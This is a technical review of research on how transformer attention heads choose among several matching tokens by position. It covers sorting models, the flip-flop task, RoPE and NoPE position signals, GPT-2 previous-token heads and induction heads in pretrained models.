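At gaps of average size, the second layer of a two-stage model attends to the correct next number about 99.5% of the time, compared with about 86% for the first layer. Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the difference to a hint that the first layer passes to the second.

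Any number in the list that is larger than the current one is an upper bound on the next number. Suppose the current number is 250 and the list also contains 262 and 270. If the first layer attends to 270, that is the wrong number, but it still limits the answer to at most 270. The MLP combines this bound with the current number, and the result becomes part of the second layer's query. That query only needs to rank keys between 250 and 270, so the second layer attends to 262.

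To examine this, Gatmiry and colleagues wrote the second layer's score as

$$s(z, x, t, y) = q(z, x) \cdot k(t, y)$$

where $z$ is the current number and $t$ is the key's number. The number that the first layer attended to is $x$ at the query's position and $y$ at the key's position. The score hardly changes with $y$. It changes a lot with $x$, and it is high in a band of keys between $z$ and $x$. The rows of this QK matrix therefore depend on the rest of the list. This makes the next-larger rule easier to satisfy, since the scores have to be in the right order only within the band. They are in fact smoother there than the first layer's scores are across the whole range.

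Gatmiry and colleagues tested whether the number the first layer attends to controls the second layer's attention. With the current number fixed at 250, they forced the first layer to attend to different numbers and recorded which key the second layer favoured. The favoured key was usually above 250 and rarely exceeded the forced number. It rose with the forced number until levelling off at about 300. When they split the first layer's attention among up to four numbers, the favoured key followed the smallest, which is useful for sorting because the smallest number gives the tightest bound.

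In a separate test, the second attention layer received only the output of the first MLP, without the embedding or the first layer's direct output. Accuracy fell by at most 0.05 percentage points in 13 of 15 two-stage models, so in those models the hint must reach the second layer through that MLP.

These causal tests make a strong case that the first layer can steer the second. It remains a hypothesis that this steering explains the 99.5% accuracy or the success on longer lists. Gatmiry and colleagues report no experiment that blocks only the hint and then measures accuracy on longer lists. The pattern also did not hold when the forced number was very close to the current one, as is usual in a long, crowded list. If the hint matters, it probably matters most at intermediate lengths, which is also where Gatmiry and colleagues place its effect. At the longest lengths, the first layer's ability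 to handle small gaps seems more important.

The candidate sets fit both explanations. At the training length, each attention layer of a two-stage model attends to about 1.5 numbers, compared with 3.6 for the first layer of a single-stage model. On lists eight times as long, the first layer attends to 3.1 numbers in a two-stage model and 8.7 in a single-stage model. But these are measurements rather than interventions, so the smaller sets could be either a cause or a result of better scores.

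### Starting weights and extra heads

Gatmiry and colleagues could control which solution the models learned by changing the scale of the starting weights. With numbers up to 128 and equal scales for both layers, 26 of 100 models became two-stage. Raising the second layer's scale from 0.01 to 0.013 increased this to all 100, while raising the first layer's scale to 0.012 instead reduced it to zero. A plausible reason is that the layer with larger starting weights learns first, and if the first layer has already solved the task, the second has little left to learn. On longer lists, the models mostly performed as expected for their type, although some did worse when the second layer's scale was too large.

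Whether a model is single-stage or two-stage also depends on the range of numbers and the size of the model. Almost all models were single-stage with numbers up to 64, and most were two-stage with numbers up to 512. At a fixed range of 256, every model with 32-dimensional embeddings was two-stage, and none with 80-dimensional embeddings was. Models seem to learn to use the second layer when one head has trouble telling neighbouring numbers apart.

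The title's claim that only one algorithm works on longer lists holds for models with one head per layer. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two heads, every model with 64-dimensional embeddings was single-stage and sorted longer lists well. Even one-layer models did so if they had two heads, so a second head can apparently replace the second stage. The two heads may divide the numbers between them, as in Urdshals and Urdshals' models, but the experiment shows that the model needs both heads, not what each one does.

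### Finding the minimum reverses the result

Finding the smallest number is the first step of sorting, and it doesn't require the ranking to change from query to query. Gatmiry and colleagues trained the same two-layer architecture to output the minimum of 16 numbers between 1 and 4,096, this time with repeats allowed. Again, some models used only the first attention layer and others needed both, but here the models that used only the first layer did better on longer lists.

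Two-stage models have trouble when many numbers lie close to the minimum, while single-stage models have more trouble with duplicates. The average gap between random numbers falls from about 240 in a list of 16 to about 16 in a list of 256. Inputs where two-stage models have trouble therefore become common as lists grow, so the extra layer is a disadvantage on long lists.

Gatmiry and colleagues attribute the models' trouble with duplicates to the margin in attention scores, which must grow with the number of competing entries. To outweigh $n$ copies of the second-smallest number together, the smallest must score more than $\ln n$ points higher than each copy, or 4.8 points for 127 copies. A second layer may help produce such margins, which would explain why two-stage models handle some duplicates better. No intervention has tested this explanation or the proposed cause of the models' trouble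 with crowded lists.

In a third task, which is closer to sorting, the model starts with an amount of money and repeatedly subtracts the largest coin value that does not exceed what is left. As in sorting, models that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with larger sets of coins, but the link was weaker and the models did not separate into two clear groups.

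## Small transformers trained to find the most recent or earliest match

Trained sorting heads often make errors on gaps between values that were rare in their training lists, and a head that selects by position can likewise fail at distances that were rare in training. The tie-breaking constructions need scores that grow with sequence length, but training only on short sequences gives a model no feedback on whether its scores would grow this way.

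### The flip-flop task and a two-layer solution

In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) trained more than 10,000 transformers on the flip-flop language, whose sequences alternate between instructions (write, read or ignore) and bits. The bit after each "read" must repeat the bit after the latest "write". For example, after "write 0, ignore 1, write 1, ignore 0, read", the next bit is 1. They scored the models only on the bits that follow a "read", because the other bits are random.

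Besides resolving the ties, the model must account for the bit sitting one token to the right of its instruction. A head that attends to the latest "write" token lands one position too early. Liu and colleagues prove that two layers with one head each can solve the task. Their position vectors have a single useful coordinate, $t/C$, where $t$ is the position and $C$ is a constant that they set to the sequence length $T$.

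The first layer flags each "write" token and the bit right after it. A query at position $i$ gives key $j$ the score

$$\frac{c}{T}\left(\tfrac32\,[x_j = \text{write}] + j\right)$$

where the bracket is 1 for a "write" token and 0 otherwise, and $c$ is a large constant. The write bonus is worth one and a half positions. A query therefore scores its own position highest unless the token just before it is a "write", in which case that token wins by half a position. The head retrieves whether the token it attends to is a "write", and the answer becomes the flag $f$.

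The second layer attends to the latest flag with the score $c\,(f_j + j/T)$. For the example above with $T = 10$, the query is the "read" at position 9:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | write | 0 | ignore | 1 | write | 1 | ignore | 0 | read |
| Flag | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score divided by $c$ | 1.1 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

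Position 6 has the highest score, and its bit is 1. As in the other tie-breaking constructions, the scale $c$ has to grow with the sequence length, here in proportion to $T \log T$.

### Perfect on familiar data, erratic elsewhere

Most of the experiments use a model with six layers, eight heads per layer and 19 million parameters. Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of it from different random seeds, each on 160,000 sequences of 512 tokens. They then tested the models on sequences of the same length with different mixtures of instructions:

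| Test set | Share of "ignore" | Writes per sequence | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| same as training | 80% | about 26 | 26,508 |
| sparse | 98% | about 3.5 | 353,875 |
| dense | 10% | about 115 | 345,781 |

The sparse sequences require a head to attend far back, past irrelevant tokens, and the dense ones require it to distinguish between many equal matches that are close together. Both kinds can occur under the training mixture, but they are rare. For example, the chance that 100 training instructions in a row contain no "write" is about 1 in 38,000.

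Except for a few that had not converged, the final models made no errors on the training mixture. Some of the unconverged models had only two layers, which is enough for the construction but was evidently hard to train. On the sparse and dense sequences, the models were mostly right but made scattered errors, which Liu and colleagues call attention glitches. The error rate differed widely between seeds, and even between checkpoints of one training run. Errors occurred at many different distances from the "write", so a simple limit on how far back the model can attend does not explain them.

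An LSTM with 133,000 parameters, trained for a twentieth as many steps as the transformers, answered every test read correctly in all 100 runs. The data therefore contained enough information to learn the rule, and the transformers' errors come from what they learned from it.

### Remedies

Mixing the rare sparse and dense sequences into the training data in equal parts reduced errors far more than any other change Liu and colleagues tried. With this mix, 6 of 25 runs made no detectable error on any of the three test sets. But the models no longer had to extrapolate, so the result is weak evidence about whether a model can learn a rule that holds outside its training data.

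More data of the original kind and more training steps helped less. They improved accuracy on sparse sequences but reduced it on dense ones. Model size had no consistent effect across 64 combinations of depth, width and number of heads.

Dropout on the embeddings, which randomly blanks out parts of them during training, cut errors on sparse sequences about a hundredfold at its strongest setting. A penalty on spread-out attention also helped on these sequences. On dense sequences, replacing the learned position encoding with a fixed one helped most. The fixed encodings tested, including ALiBi and RoPE, had no clear benefit on sparse sequences.

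Liu and colleagues found it extremely difficult to improve both kinds of sequence reliably. This fits the trade-off between match bonus and recency slope, but they did not measure slopes in the large models, so the link is a guess.

The models' internals give another reason for caution. In a six-layer model trained with the penalty on spread-out attention, one first-layer head attended exactly to the latest "write". Without the penalty, attention was diffuse, and a wrong token sometimes got more weight than the right one even when the model answered correctly. The vectors the head retrieved compensated for the misplaced weight, much as the OV matrix does in some sorting models.

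Liu and colleagues also tested pretrained models available in 2023. They rewrote the task as sentences in which Alice turns a light on or off while Bob eats fruit, then asked whether the light was on. GPT-2, Pythia and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX all became less accurate as the sequence grew, though larger models did better. In May 2023, ChatGPT with GPT-4 handled short flip-flop sequences but failed on one of length 1,000. These models are several generations old, so their errors are poor evidence about current models.

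### Why a learned recency slope can drift

In a smaller experiment on sequence length, Liu and colleagues simplified the task so that a single token both writes and carries the bit, which a model with one layer and one head can handle. They trained such a model, with linear position vectors, on 500-token sequences in which half the tokens were writes, then tested it on 834 tokens with writes only at positions 1 and 34. Early queries attended to the latest write. Later queries attended to it less, and those near the end attended almost entirely to recent tokens that write nothing.

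Their explanation comes from the position-position part of the score, which with linear position vectors is proportional to $i \cdot j$. Take an invented head with the score

$$s_{ij} = 2i\,[x_j = \text{write}] + j + \beta\, i j$$

With $\beta = 0$, the head works at any length because a write always scores at least $2i$, other tokens score at most $i$, and later writes outscore earlier ones. With $\beta = 0.01$, the recency slope gets steeper as the query moves right, and from position 102 the query's own token outscores a lone write at position 1. With $\beta = -0.01$, the slope flattens as the query moves right and reverses past position 100, so the earliest write then outscores later ones.

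Liu and colleagues prove the general version, that a one-layer head with linear position vectors can find the latest write at every length only if the coefficient of $i \cdot j$ is exactly zero. Training on a fixed length does not enforce this. With $\beta = 0.001$, the invented head makes no mistakes until about position 1,000, so sequences of 500 tokens would not expose the flaw.

The drift in the experiment looks like the positive-$\beta$ case, but Liu and colleagues offer this only as a possible cause. The gap of 800 tokens was also far longer than any gap likely in training, where every second token was a write, so the test cannot separate the effect of length from that of spacing.

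Some one-layer models trained with the attention penalty made the opposite error and attended strongly to an early write instead of the latest one. This happened more often when half the training tokens were writes than when a tenth were. One possible reason is that the causal mask lets more queries attend to early positions than late ones, so training reinforces attention to early positions more often.

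The theorem does not apply to most current language models. ALiBi and RoPE depend only on the distance between query and key, so neither has a term in $i \cdot j$.

### Looking up by position and by content under RoPE

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026) trained RoPE models on two tasks with the same structure, one depending on position and the other on content. Each model had 12 layers with one head per layer and was trained on 17-token inputs.

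In the number task, each number is how many tokens to go back. In "C K 2 1", the final 1 leads to the 2, which leads two tokens back to C. In the letter task, each token is a pair of characters, and if the second is a letter, it matches the first letter of an earlier pair. In "C2 K5 GC DG", the last pair leads to GC, which leads to C2. The chains had one to four steps.

The number model needed both heads whose attention follows positions and heads whose attention follows tokens, as measured by a score that distinguishes the two. The letter model used only heads that follow tokens. In the number model, the first layer resolves each number that points directly at a letter by copying that letter to the number's position. The next layer resolves numbers that point at those positions, and so on. Later layers only carry the answer forward.

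Urrutia and colleagues show that a head with a single RoPE angle $\theta$ can perform one step of either task. The number task needs only the phase shift that lets a RoPE head favour a chosen distance. All keys are the same arrow, and the query's number $m$ sets that distance, so a key at distance $d$ scores

$$\cos\big((d - m)\,\theta\big)$$

In the letter task, each of the eight letters has its own direction, and neighboring directions are $\omega = 45$ degrees apart. A key whose first letter is $u$ places from the target letter scores $\cos(u\omega + d\theta)$. A match has $u = 0$, so it scores $\cos(d\theta)$, which is close to 1 if $\theta$ is small.

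The number head has a problem with length, because some other distance eventually turns the arrow by nearly a whole number of circles. Divide the circle into $n$ equal arcs and mark the rotations for distances 0 to $n$. Two of these $n + 1$ marks must share an arc, so some distance up to $n$ brings the arrow to within $2\pi/n$ of where it started. The lead of the best key over the runner-up is therefore at most $2\pi^2/n^2$, whatever the angle. The letter head's lead is at most $1 - \cos(\omega - n\theta)$, which shrinks slowly if $\theta$ is small and not at all if $\theta = 0$. With $\theta = 0.0027$, an average speed that Urrutia and colleagues measured in one layer of the letter model, the limits are:

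| Input length | Largest possible lead, number head | Largest possible lead, letter head |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 0.002 | 0.13 |
| 200 | 0.0005 | 0.03 |

The angles in the trained models were consistent with this. The first four layers of the number model turned at average speeds of 0.87 to 1 radian per token, while every layer of the letter model except the first turned at 0.003 to 0.012.

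To test longer inputs, Urrutia and colleagues added tokens at the start, before the part that contains the answer. The number model tolerated almost no extra length. The letter model stayed above 90% accuracy up to 850 tokens, 53 times its training length. The letter model's advantage agrees with the ordering of the two limits, but 850 tokens is well past the point where the letter head's limit reaches zero, about 291 tokens for $\theta = 0.0027$. The trained letter model must therefore do something more robust than the one-angle construction, perhaps by combining many angles.

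### One match is easier than several

The letter results do not show that the model can break ties, because Urrutia and colleagues define the task so that an input never contains two conflicting matches.

Their construction would handle ties badly. It prefers recent matches, because $\cos(d\theta)$ falls with distance, but with $\theta = 0.0027$, a match 5 tokens back scores only 0.0007 higher than a match 15 tokens back. If the head multiplies its scores by 20, a match scores about 5 points higher than the nearest wrong letter on short inputs, but the nearer match gets only 1.5% more weight than the farther one, so the head would average the two.

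Even with a single match, current models lose accuracy as inputs grow. Urrutia and colleagues gave one-step versions of both tasks to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, with reasoning switched off:

| Model | Number task, 16 tokens | Number task, 100 tokens | Letter task, 16 tokens | Letter task, 100 tokens | Letter task, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 87% | 8% | 98% | 85% | 40% |
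| GPT 5.5 | 56% | 7% | 95% | 66% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 34% | 6% | 89% | 86% | 80% |

The comparison somewhat favours the letter task. Urrutia and colleagues kept only models that scored at least 85% on it at 16 tokens, which excluded three others, but set no minimum score for the number task. A longer list also allows larger counts, so the number task can get harder for reasons unrelated to RoPE. The decline on the letter task is harder to attribute to other causes, but that task tests finding a single match, not choosing the latest of several.

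### Copying and memory in a rule-based chatbot

A conversation requires both kinds of tie-breaking, toward the most recent match and toward the earliest. In *Representing Rule-based Chatbots with Transformers*, Friedman, Panigrahi and Chen (2024) trained eight-layer transformers to imitate ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that answers by rearranging the user's words. For example, ELIZA turns "It seems like you hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" The training conversations used single letters as words, and the models had no position encodings.

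To build a reply, the model has to copy a stretch of the user's input. Friedman and colleagues describe a hand-built induction head that does this by finding an earlier place where the same tokens occurred and copying the token that came next. Their version matches the last two tokens and, if several places match, chooses the earliest. When copying "c d e c d f", it correctly writes "e" after the first "c d". After the second, it attends to the first "c d" again and writes "e" instead of "f".

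Breaking ties towards the latest place would move the error to the first "c d", after which the head would write "f". Neither tie-breaking direction copies this stretch correctly. The head needs either a longer match ("e c d" occurs only once) or a count of the tokens it has already copied.

The hand-built head follows the earliest-match rule, but Friedman and colleagues did not measure how their trained heads break ties. They found that trained models share the hand-built head's weakness. They trained models on data with different amounts of repetition, then compared how the final layer scored keys with the right preceding tokens but the wrong position against keys with the right position but the wrong preceding tokens. Models trained on data with little repetition gave higher scores to the keys with the right tokens when at least three preceding tokens matched. The model trained on the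 least repetitive data did well on similar data and much worse on repetitive data.

The model trained on moderately repetitive data performed best across the different datasets, and only this model favoured the right position even for the longest matches. Models trained on less repetitive data, which relied more on content, held up better when the stretches to copy grew from at most 20 tokens to as many as 50, in agreement with the results on the number and letter tasks. These comparisons use average scores, and no final-layer head followed position or content alone.

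Other parts of ELIZA test the latest and earliest match more directly. If the user says "sorry" repeatedly, ELIZA steps through a list of replies, so the model has to identify which one it gave last. Friedman and colleagues replaced the latest reply with a different one from the list. The next time the user said "sorry", the model almost always gave the reply that follows the replacement in the list. The edit would not have had this effect if the model had relied on the earliest reply or counted how often the user had said "sorry".

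ELIZA also stores certain remarks and later brings them up again, oldest first. When Friedman and colleagues overwrote a reply in which the model had recalled a remark, the model almost always recalled the same remark again at the next opportunity. The model apparently uses its own previous replies to identify the earliest unused remark.

### Tie-breaking on longer sequences

These edits are the best evidence that transformers can learn to choose between several matches, even without position encodings. But they show only which earlier reply matters, not which attention scores select it. The conversations also had at most 512 tokens in both training and testing, and even within that length, accuracy on stored remarks fell as the remark lay further back.

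Only Liu and colleagues' one-layer model was tested on choosing between competing matches in sequences longer than its training data, and its position term failed. The letter model handled far longer inputs, but its task needs no position term. Li and Cotterell's models could not read the last symbol of longer strings, which is consistent with the evidence from the drifting head. The evidence supports a learned recency preference that works over the distances common in training. None of these experiments found one that stays reliable as sequences grow, but they cover few architectures, and none tested a deep RoPE model on longer sequences with several conflicting matches.

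## Position preferences measured in pretrained models

Pretrained models learn from ordinary text, which contains no task that isolates position. Researchers therefore infer an attention head's position preference by scrambling the input, removing the position signal, or repeating a word.

### The position helix in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 heads and a learned vector for each of 1,024 positions. These vectors trace a helix along the three directions in which they vary most. On average, 69 of the 144 heads attend most to the token one position back. Heads that do this strongly are called previous-token heads.

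Averaging the position vectors within each group of ten consecutive positions hardly changes GPT-2 small's output. The model still completes a copied phrase with more than 99% confidence, and its main previous-token heads keep nearly the same attention pattern. Performance starts to break down only when the groups reach 50 or 100 positions. These heads evidently don't use the obvious method of searching for the position vector one step back along the helix.

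The precise order comes from the causal mask. Some early heads spread their attention roughly evenly over the tokens the mask allows, and each position can attend to one more token than the position before it, so the heads' output carries information about position. Feeding the model one word repeated 1,024 times and subtracting the average state isolates this information. At layer 2, the resulting vectors form a helix in nearly the same three dimensions as the helix of the original position vectors, but with a different shape. Blocking every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3 disrupts a later previous-token head, even though those original vectors are intact.

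In head L2H2 (layer 2, head 2, counting from 0), the query points along the tangent to the helix rather than at a position on it, so near the query's position the score rises steadily to the right. This separates neighbouring positions much better than pointing at a position would. On a circle of radius 1 that makes one turn every 500 positions (an invented figure), a query along the tangent gives neighbours scores that differ by 0.013. A query that points at a position scores it only 0.00008 higher than the one next to it, because a cosine is flat at its peak.

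A score that rises to the right would normally make the head attend to its own position. L2H2 avoids this with a negative match term, which lowers the score of any key whose token matches the query's. Suppose each step to the right adds 1 point and a match subtracts 3 (again invented). For the last word of "the cat sat down", the four scores are 1, 2, 3 and 1, so the head attends to "sat". For the last word of "the cat sat sat", both copies of "sat" lose 3 points, so the scores are 1, 2, 0 and 1 and the head attends to "cat", two tokens back. GPT-2's previous-token heads do have trouble when a token occurs twice in a row.

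Head L4H11 is far more precise, giving the previous token about a hundred times as much attention as all other tokens combined, against about twice as much for L3H3. Its scores peak one token back, whereas L2H2's dip at the current token. Averaging the layer's position information in groups of ten badly damages L2H2 but hardly affects L4H11, which suggests that L4H11 mostly combines what earlier previous-token heads have written to the residual stream.

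Later layers use this signal for copying. On one prompt, GPT-2 predicts "turtle" with 99% probability. Redirecting L4H11's attention and doubling its output makes "pirate" the most likely next token, at 65%. Redirecting the attention without doubling the output has little effect, possibly because later layers also read the earlier heads' output directly.

### Fast and slow rotations in Gemma 7B

*Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues, 2024) proves that RoPE gives a head abilities it would otherwise lack. It defines a previous-token pattern as one where the head puts more than $1 - \varepsilon$ of its attention on the token before the query, for every query up to a chosen length and any $\varepsilon > 0$. In a diagonal pattern, the head puts that attention on the query's own position instead.

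A head without position encoding cannot learn to attend consistently to the current token or to the previous one, because repeated tokens have identical keys. If the input is one token repeated, every visible position gets an equal share of attention, so at the tenth token each position gets a tenth. A RoPE head can learn both patterns, using equal queries and keys for the current token and the phase shift described earlier for the previous token. The limit applies to a single head whose inputs carry no position information. In a deep model, earlier layers can supply it, as they do in GPT-2 small.

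Google's Gemma 7B seems to have learned something very close to the RoPE construction. Each of its heads has 128 pairs of coordinates, and each pair contributes at most the length of its query arrow times the length of its key arrow to the score. Barbero and colleagues therefore measured those lengths on ten Shakespeare quotations. In every layer, slowly rotating pairs had much longer arrows on average than fast ones. The fast pairs' arrows had noticeable length mainly in the first and last layers.

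Heads 5 and 8 in the first layer were exceptions that used the fast pairs. Head 5 attends to the query's own position and head 8 to the previous token, whatever the tokens are. Fast pairs suit this because their contribution drops sharply over a distance of one token. The slowest pair turns so little that moving one token changes its contribution by about five parts in a billion. It is therefore useless for finding the previous token but good for comparing content across long distances.

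Barbero and colleagues suspect that the slow pairs carry content, but the evidence is weaker because arrow lengths only limit how much a pair can contribute. One head they examined seems to use both fast and slow pairs. In this head, a token that follows an apostrophe attends to the apostrophe, and other tokens attend to the beginning-of-sequence token. The fast pairs appear to detect whether the apostrophe is one token back, and Barbero and colleagues believe that a band of slow pairs produces the attention to the beginning-of-sequence token.

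They also tested the idea by training 2-billion-parameter models with only some of the pairs rotating. If slow pairs match content, their rotation should be dispensable. Lower perplexity means better prediction:

| Pairs that rotate | Perplexity, Wiki | Perplexity, FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.859 | 6.643 |
| fastest quarter | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| slowest three quarters | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| fastest three quarters | 4.441 | 6.442 |
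| all (standard RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |

As predicted, stopping the slowest quarter of the rotations does no harm. But it improves on standard RoPE by only about 0.5% on one dataset and almost nothing on the other, and on Wiki even stopping the fastest quarter does slightly better than standard RoPE. Some rotation clearly helps a lot.

### Separating heads that follow position from heads that follow tokens

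*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (Urrutia, Salas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pair of scores that, unlike inspecting attention plots one by one, scales to a whole model. Under their definitions, a head is positional on a given input if its attention scores stay in place when the keys are swapped, and symbolic if the scores move with the keys.

A head can be both purely positional and purely symbolic only if it gives every key the same score. Urrutia and colleagues prove that the variance of a head's attention scores is at most the sum of its mean squared deviation from positional behaviour and its mean squared deviation from symbolic behaviour. If both deviations are near zero, the scores are nearly equal and attention is almost uniform.

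The test on pretrained models used prompts with 256 statements of the form "Alice likes the color Red", followed by a question about one person. Two blocks of the prompt were then swapped, and the average attention on each block was compared before and after. Suppose the earlier and later positions received 0.6 and 0.1 before the swap, and 0.1 and 0.6 after it. The attention has moved with the content, so the symbolic comparison gives a cosine similarity of 1 and the positional comparison gives only 0.32. If both blocks received 0.3 before and after, both comparisons give 1, which is the uniform case.

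In the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, early heads tended to be positional and late heads symbolic. Urrutia and colleagues then scored each rotation speed within a head. Slowly rotating pairs of dimensions behaved symbolically, and moderately fast pairs behaved positionally. This extends the pattern Barbero and colleagues found in selected heads to the whole model. Similar analyses covered models from the Qwen 2 and Llama 3 families.

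The fastest pairs, however, scored high on both measures and so had nearly uniform attention. That seems to conflict with the Gemma 7B heads that use those pairs to find the previous token. The block averages may explain the difference, because a block about as long as a sentence can average out the fastest pair's six-token cycle, which makes a head that looks one token back hard to detect.

These scores describe behaviour and depend on the prompt. Heads looked mostly symbolic when the question was about the first statement, and the balance shifted as the question moved to later statements.

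Urrutia and colleagues ran a causal test by controlling which rotation speeds a head could use, but only in small models trained from scratch. Each model had one layer and one head with a single rotation angle. One task was to give the symbol at a given position, and the other was to find the entry that matched a given symbol. Models learned the position task only with fairly large angles and the matching task only with small ones. When the angle was too small for the position task, accuracy fell most for answers in the middle of the input. When it was too large for the matching task, accuracy was highest in the middle. This is good evidence that the available speeds limit what a head can learn, but it doesn't show what removing those speeds from a pretrained model would do.

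### Removing position from in-context heads

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, intervened on position in pretrained models. They gave Llama-7B and GPT-J four example sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", then a fifth sentence to classify. Models in this setting tend to favour the labels nearest the end, which is called recency bias.

Yu and Ananiadou found the 12 heads in each model that matter most for the task. Disabling them cut average accuracy from 87.6% to 24.4%. These heads retrieve the label from each example, and their attention scores determine how much each label counts. When the examples with the correct label moved from the end of the list to the beginning, attention to that label fell.

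They then removed the effect of position from these heads and recomputed the scores. Attention to near labels fell and attention to far labels rose, so the position signal had been shifting attention toward later labels. Both models use RoPE, so they presumably computed the new scores from the queries and keys without the rotation.

Most of the sensitivity to order survived. Yu and Ananiadou compared four orderings of the examples and measured the standard deviation across them, in attention and in accuracy. After the removal, this much was left:

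| Share of the spread that remained | Llama-7B | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| attention scores | 60% | 62% |
| accuracy | 77% | 89% |

The effect also varied between datasets. For Llama-7B, the spread in accuracy on movie reviews fell from 0.30 to 0.18, but on news topics it fell only from 0.42 to 0.39.

Yu and Ananiadou attribute the remaining recency bias to shallow layers, where the last position has already taken up more information from nearby examples than from distant ones. If so, part of this bias is in the query before the 12 heads compute any score. They did not test this explanation. The spread across orderings also includes any other effect of order, so the table only roughly measures the remaining recency bias.

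### Relative position without an encoding

Some recent models use no position encoding (NoPE) in some of their attention layers. They alternate global layers, where a position can attend to all earlier tokens, with local layers that mix only nearby information. Kimi K3, a large open model from 2026, is one example. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (Dawes, Alonso and colleagues, September 2026) explains how the global layers can still attend more to recent tokens.

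Their account starts with a sliding-window layer, in which each position attends to the last $w$ tokens. Suppose that it weights them equally and that the vectors it retrieves are unrelated to one another. Its output is then a moving average, and two positions $d$ tokens apart share $w - d$ of their $w$ terms. The cosine similarity of their outputs is about

$$1 - \frac{d}{w}$$

until $d$ reaches $w$, and zero after that. If the layer instead averages over all earlier tokens, the similarity between positions $i$ and $i-d$ is about $\sqrt{(i-d+1)/(i+1)}$, which barely changes with distance once the text is long:

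| Distance in tokens | 1 | 10 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 64 tokens | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0 |
| All earlier tokens, from position 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The residual stream after a local layer contains a distance signal whose scale does not depend on the length of the text. A later head can turn this signal into a preference for certain distances through its matrix $M = W_Q W_K^\top$, which determines which kinds of similarity raise the score. With random starting weights, $M$ favours no distance on average, so training has to align it with the signal.

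Dawes and colleagues checked each step in models with 120 million and 350 million parameters. Before training, the outputs of sliding-window layers already had the predicted similarity profile, and training strengthened it. The global heads started with almost no dependence on distance and developed a preference for recent tokens early in training. Shorter windows gave a stronger signal in the residual stream and a lower loss. When the local layers also lacked RoPE and their windows were large, the heads' preferences became erratic and performance collapsed.

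That last comparison comes closest to a causal test, but changing the window also changes what content a layer can mix, and the models are small. The mechanism is still consistent with GPT-2 small, where averaging under the causal mask also puts position into the residual stream, and it explains why the impossibility proof for a head without position encoding does not apply to a whole model.

Under the simple formula, two matches that are both more than a window away get a similarity of zero, so the signal cannot break the tie in favour of the later one. Stacking several local layers would extend the signal's reach.

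### Recall after a repeated word

In *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers*, Mistry, Bajaj and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-sized models and measured how position affects their induction heads, which copy what followed an earlier match. They gave each model 500 tokens in random order, followed by the same 500 tokens again, and averaged the attention scores at each distance from the matching token.

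The heads showed a narrow peak just after the match, which faded over about three tokens, and a slope that favoured later positions. In the small model trained on Wikipedia text, the slope rose from zero before training to about 0.003 points per token by the end. This is so shallow that a match 100 tokens later than another gets only about 1.3 times the weight, and a ninefold advantage would require a gap of about 760 tokens, in a model whose context is 1,024. The slope is an average over induction heads, and individual heads may be steeper. Models trained on larger datasets had more irregular profiles, and Mistry and colleagues did not fit a slope to them.

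In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) gave larger models a list of 500 common words in random order, repeated the word from the middle of the list, and recorded the probability of each listed word as the next token. Averaging over 5,000 shuffles removed the effect of word meaning. The instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Qwen and Gemma gave the highest probability to the word that had followed the repeated one. Llama gave nearly equal probabilities to all the words. Words near the end of the list were slightly more likely in Llama, Mistral and Gemma.

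Removing the heads that behaved most like induction heads lowered the peak in the models that had one:

| Instruction-tuned model | Probability of the next word, 1 head removed | 100 heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Removing 100 other heads at random usually raised the peak, so the drop is not a general effect of removing heads. These experiments show that induction heads are responsible for the tendency to continue an earlier sequence. They provide little evidence about ties, because each repeated word had exactly one earlier occurrence.

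### Choosing between equal matches

A head's preference for nearby positions does not show that it chooses the latest of several equal matches. L2H2 in GPT-2 small favours recent positions but lowers the score of every matching token. The average slope in Mistry and colleagues' models also favours later positions, but it is so shallow that two matches a few tokens apart would get almost equal weight. A test of tie-breaking needs several matches that differ only in position.

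Repeated words in natural sentences often don't meet that condition. Boguraev, Yao and Mahowald (2026), in *France or Spain or Germany or France*, studied sentences that name one country twice. One example says that Mary will study philosophy in France or Spain, or mathematics in Germany or France. When the text continues with "She will go to France or Spain or Germany or", larger models usually predict "France" again. In Llama 2 7B, the nine most important induction heads attended strongly to the second "France" in the opening sentence.

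These heads may be matching the preceding words rather than preferring the latest match. In a control sentence that mentioned France, Germany and Italy, "but especially France", they did not attend to the final "France", although it was again the latest match. They also attended much less when the original sentence ended in "France or Germany" instead of "Germany or France".

The two copies of "France" also have different internal states. When Boguraev and colleagues patched the state of one copy into an ambiguous "France", the model became more likely to continue with the subject paired with that copy. The keys available to the heads therefore carried different context. One of the smallest models, with 70 million parameters, did show a cruder recency effect in the control, repeating the latest country to produce "Germany or Germany".

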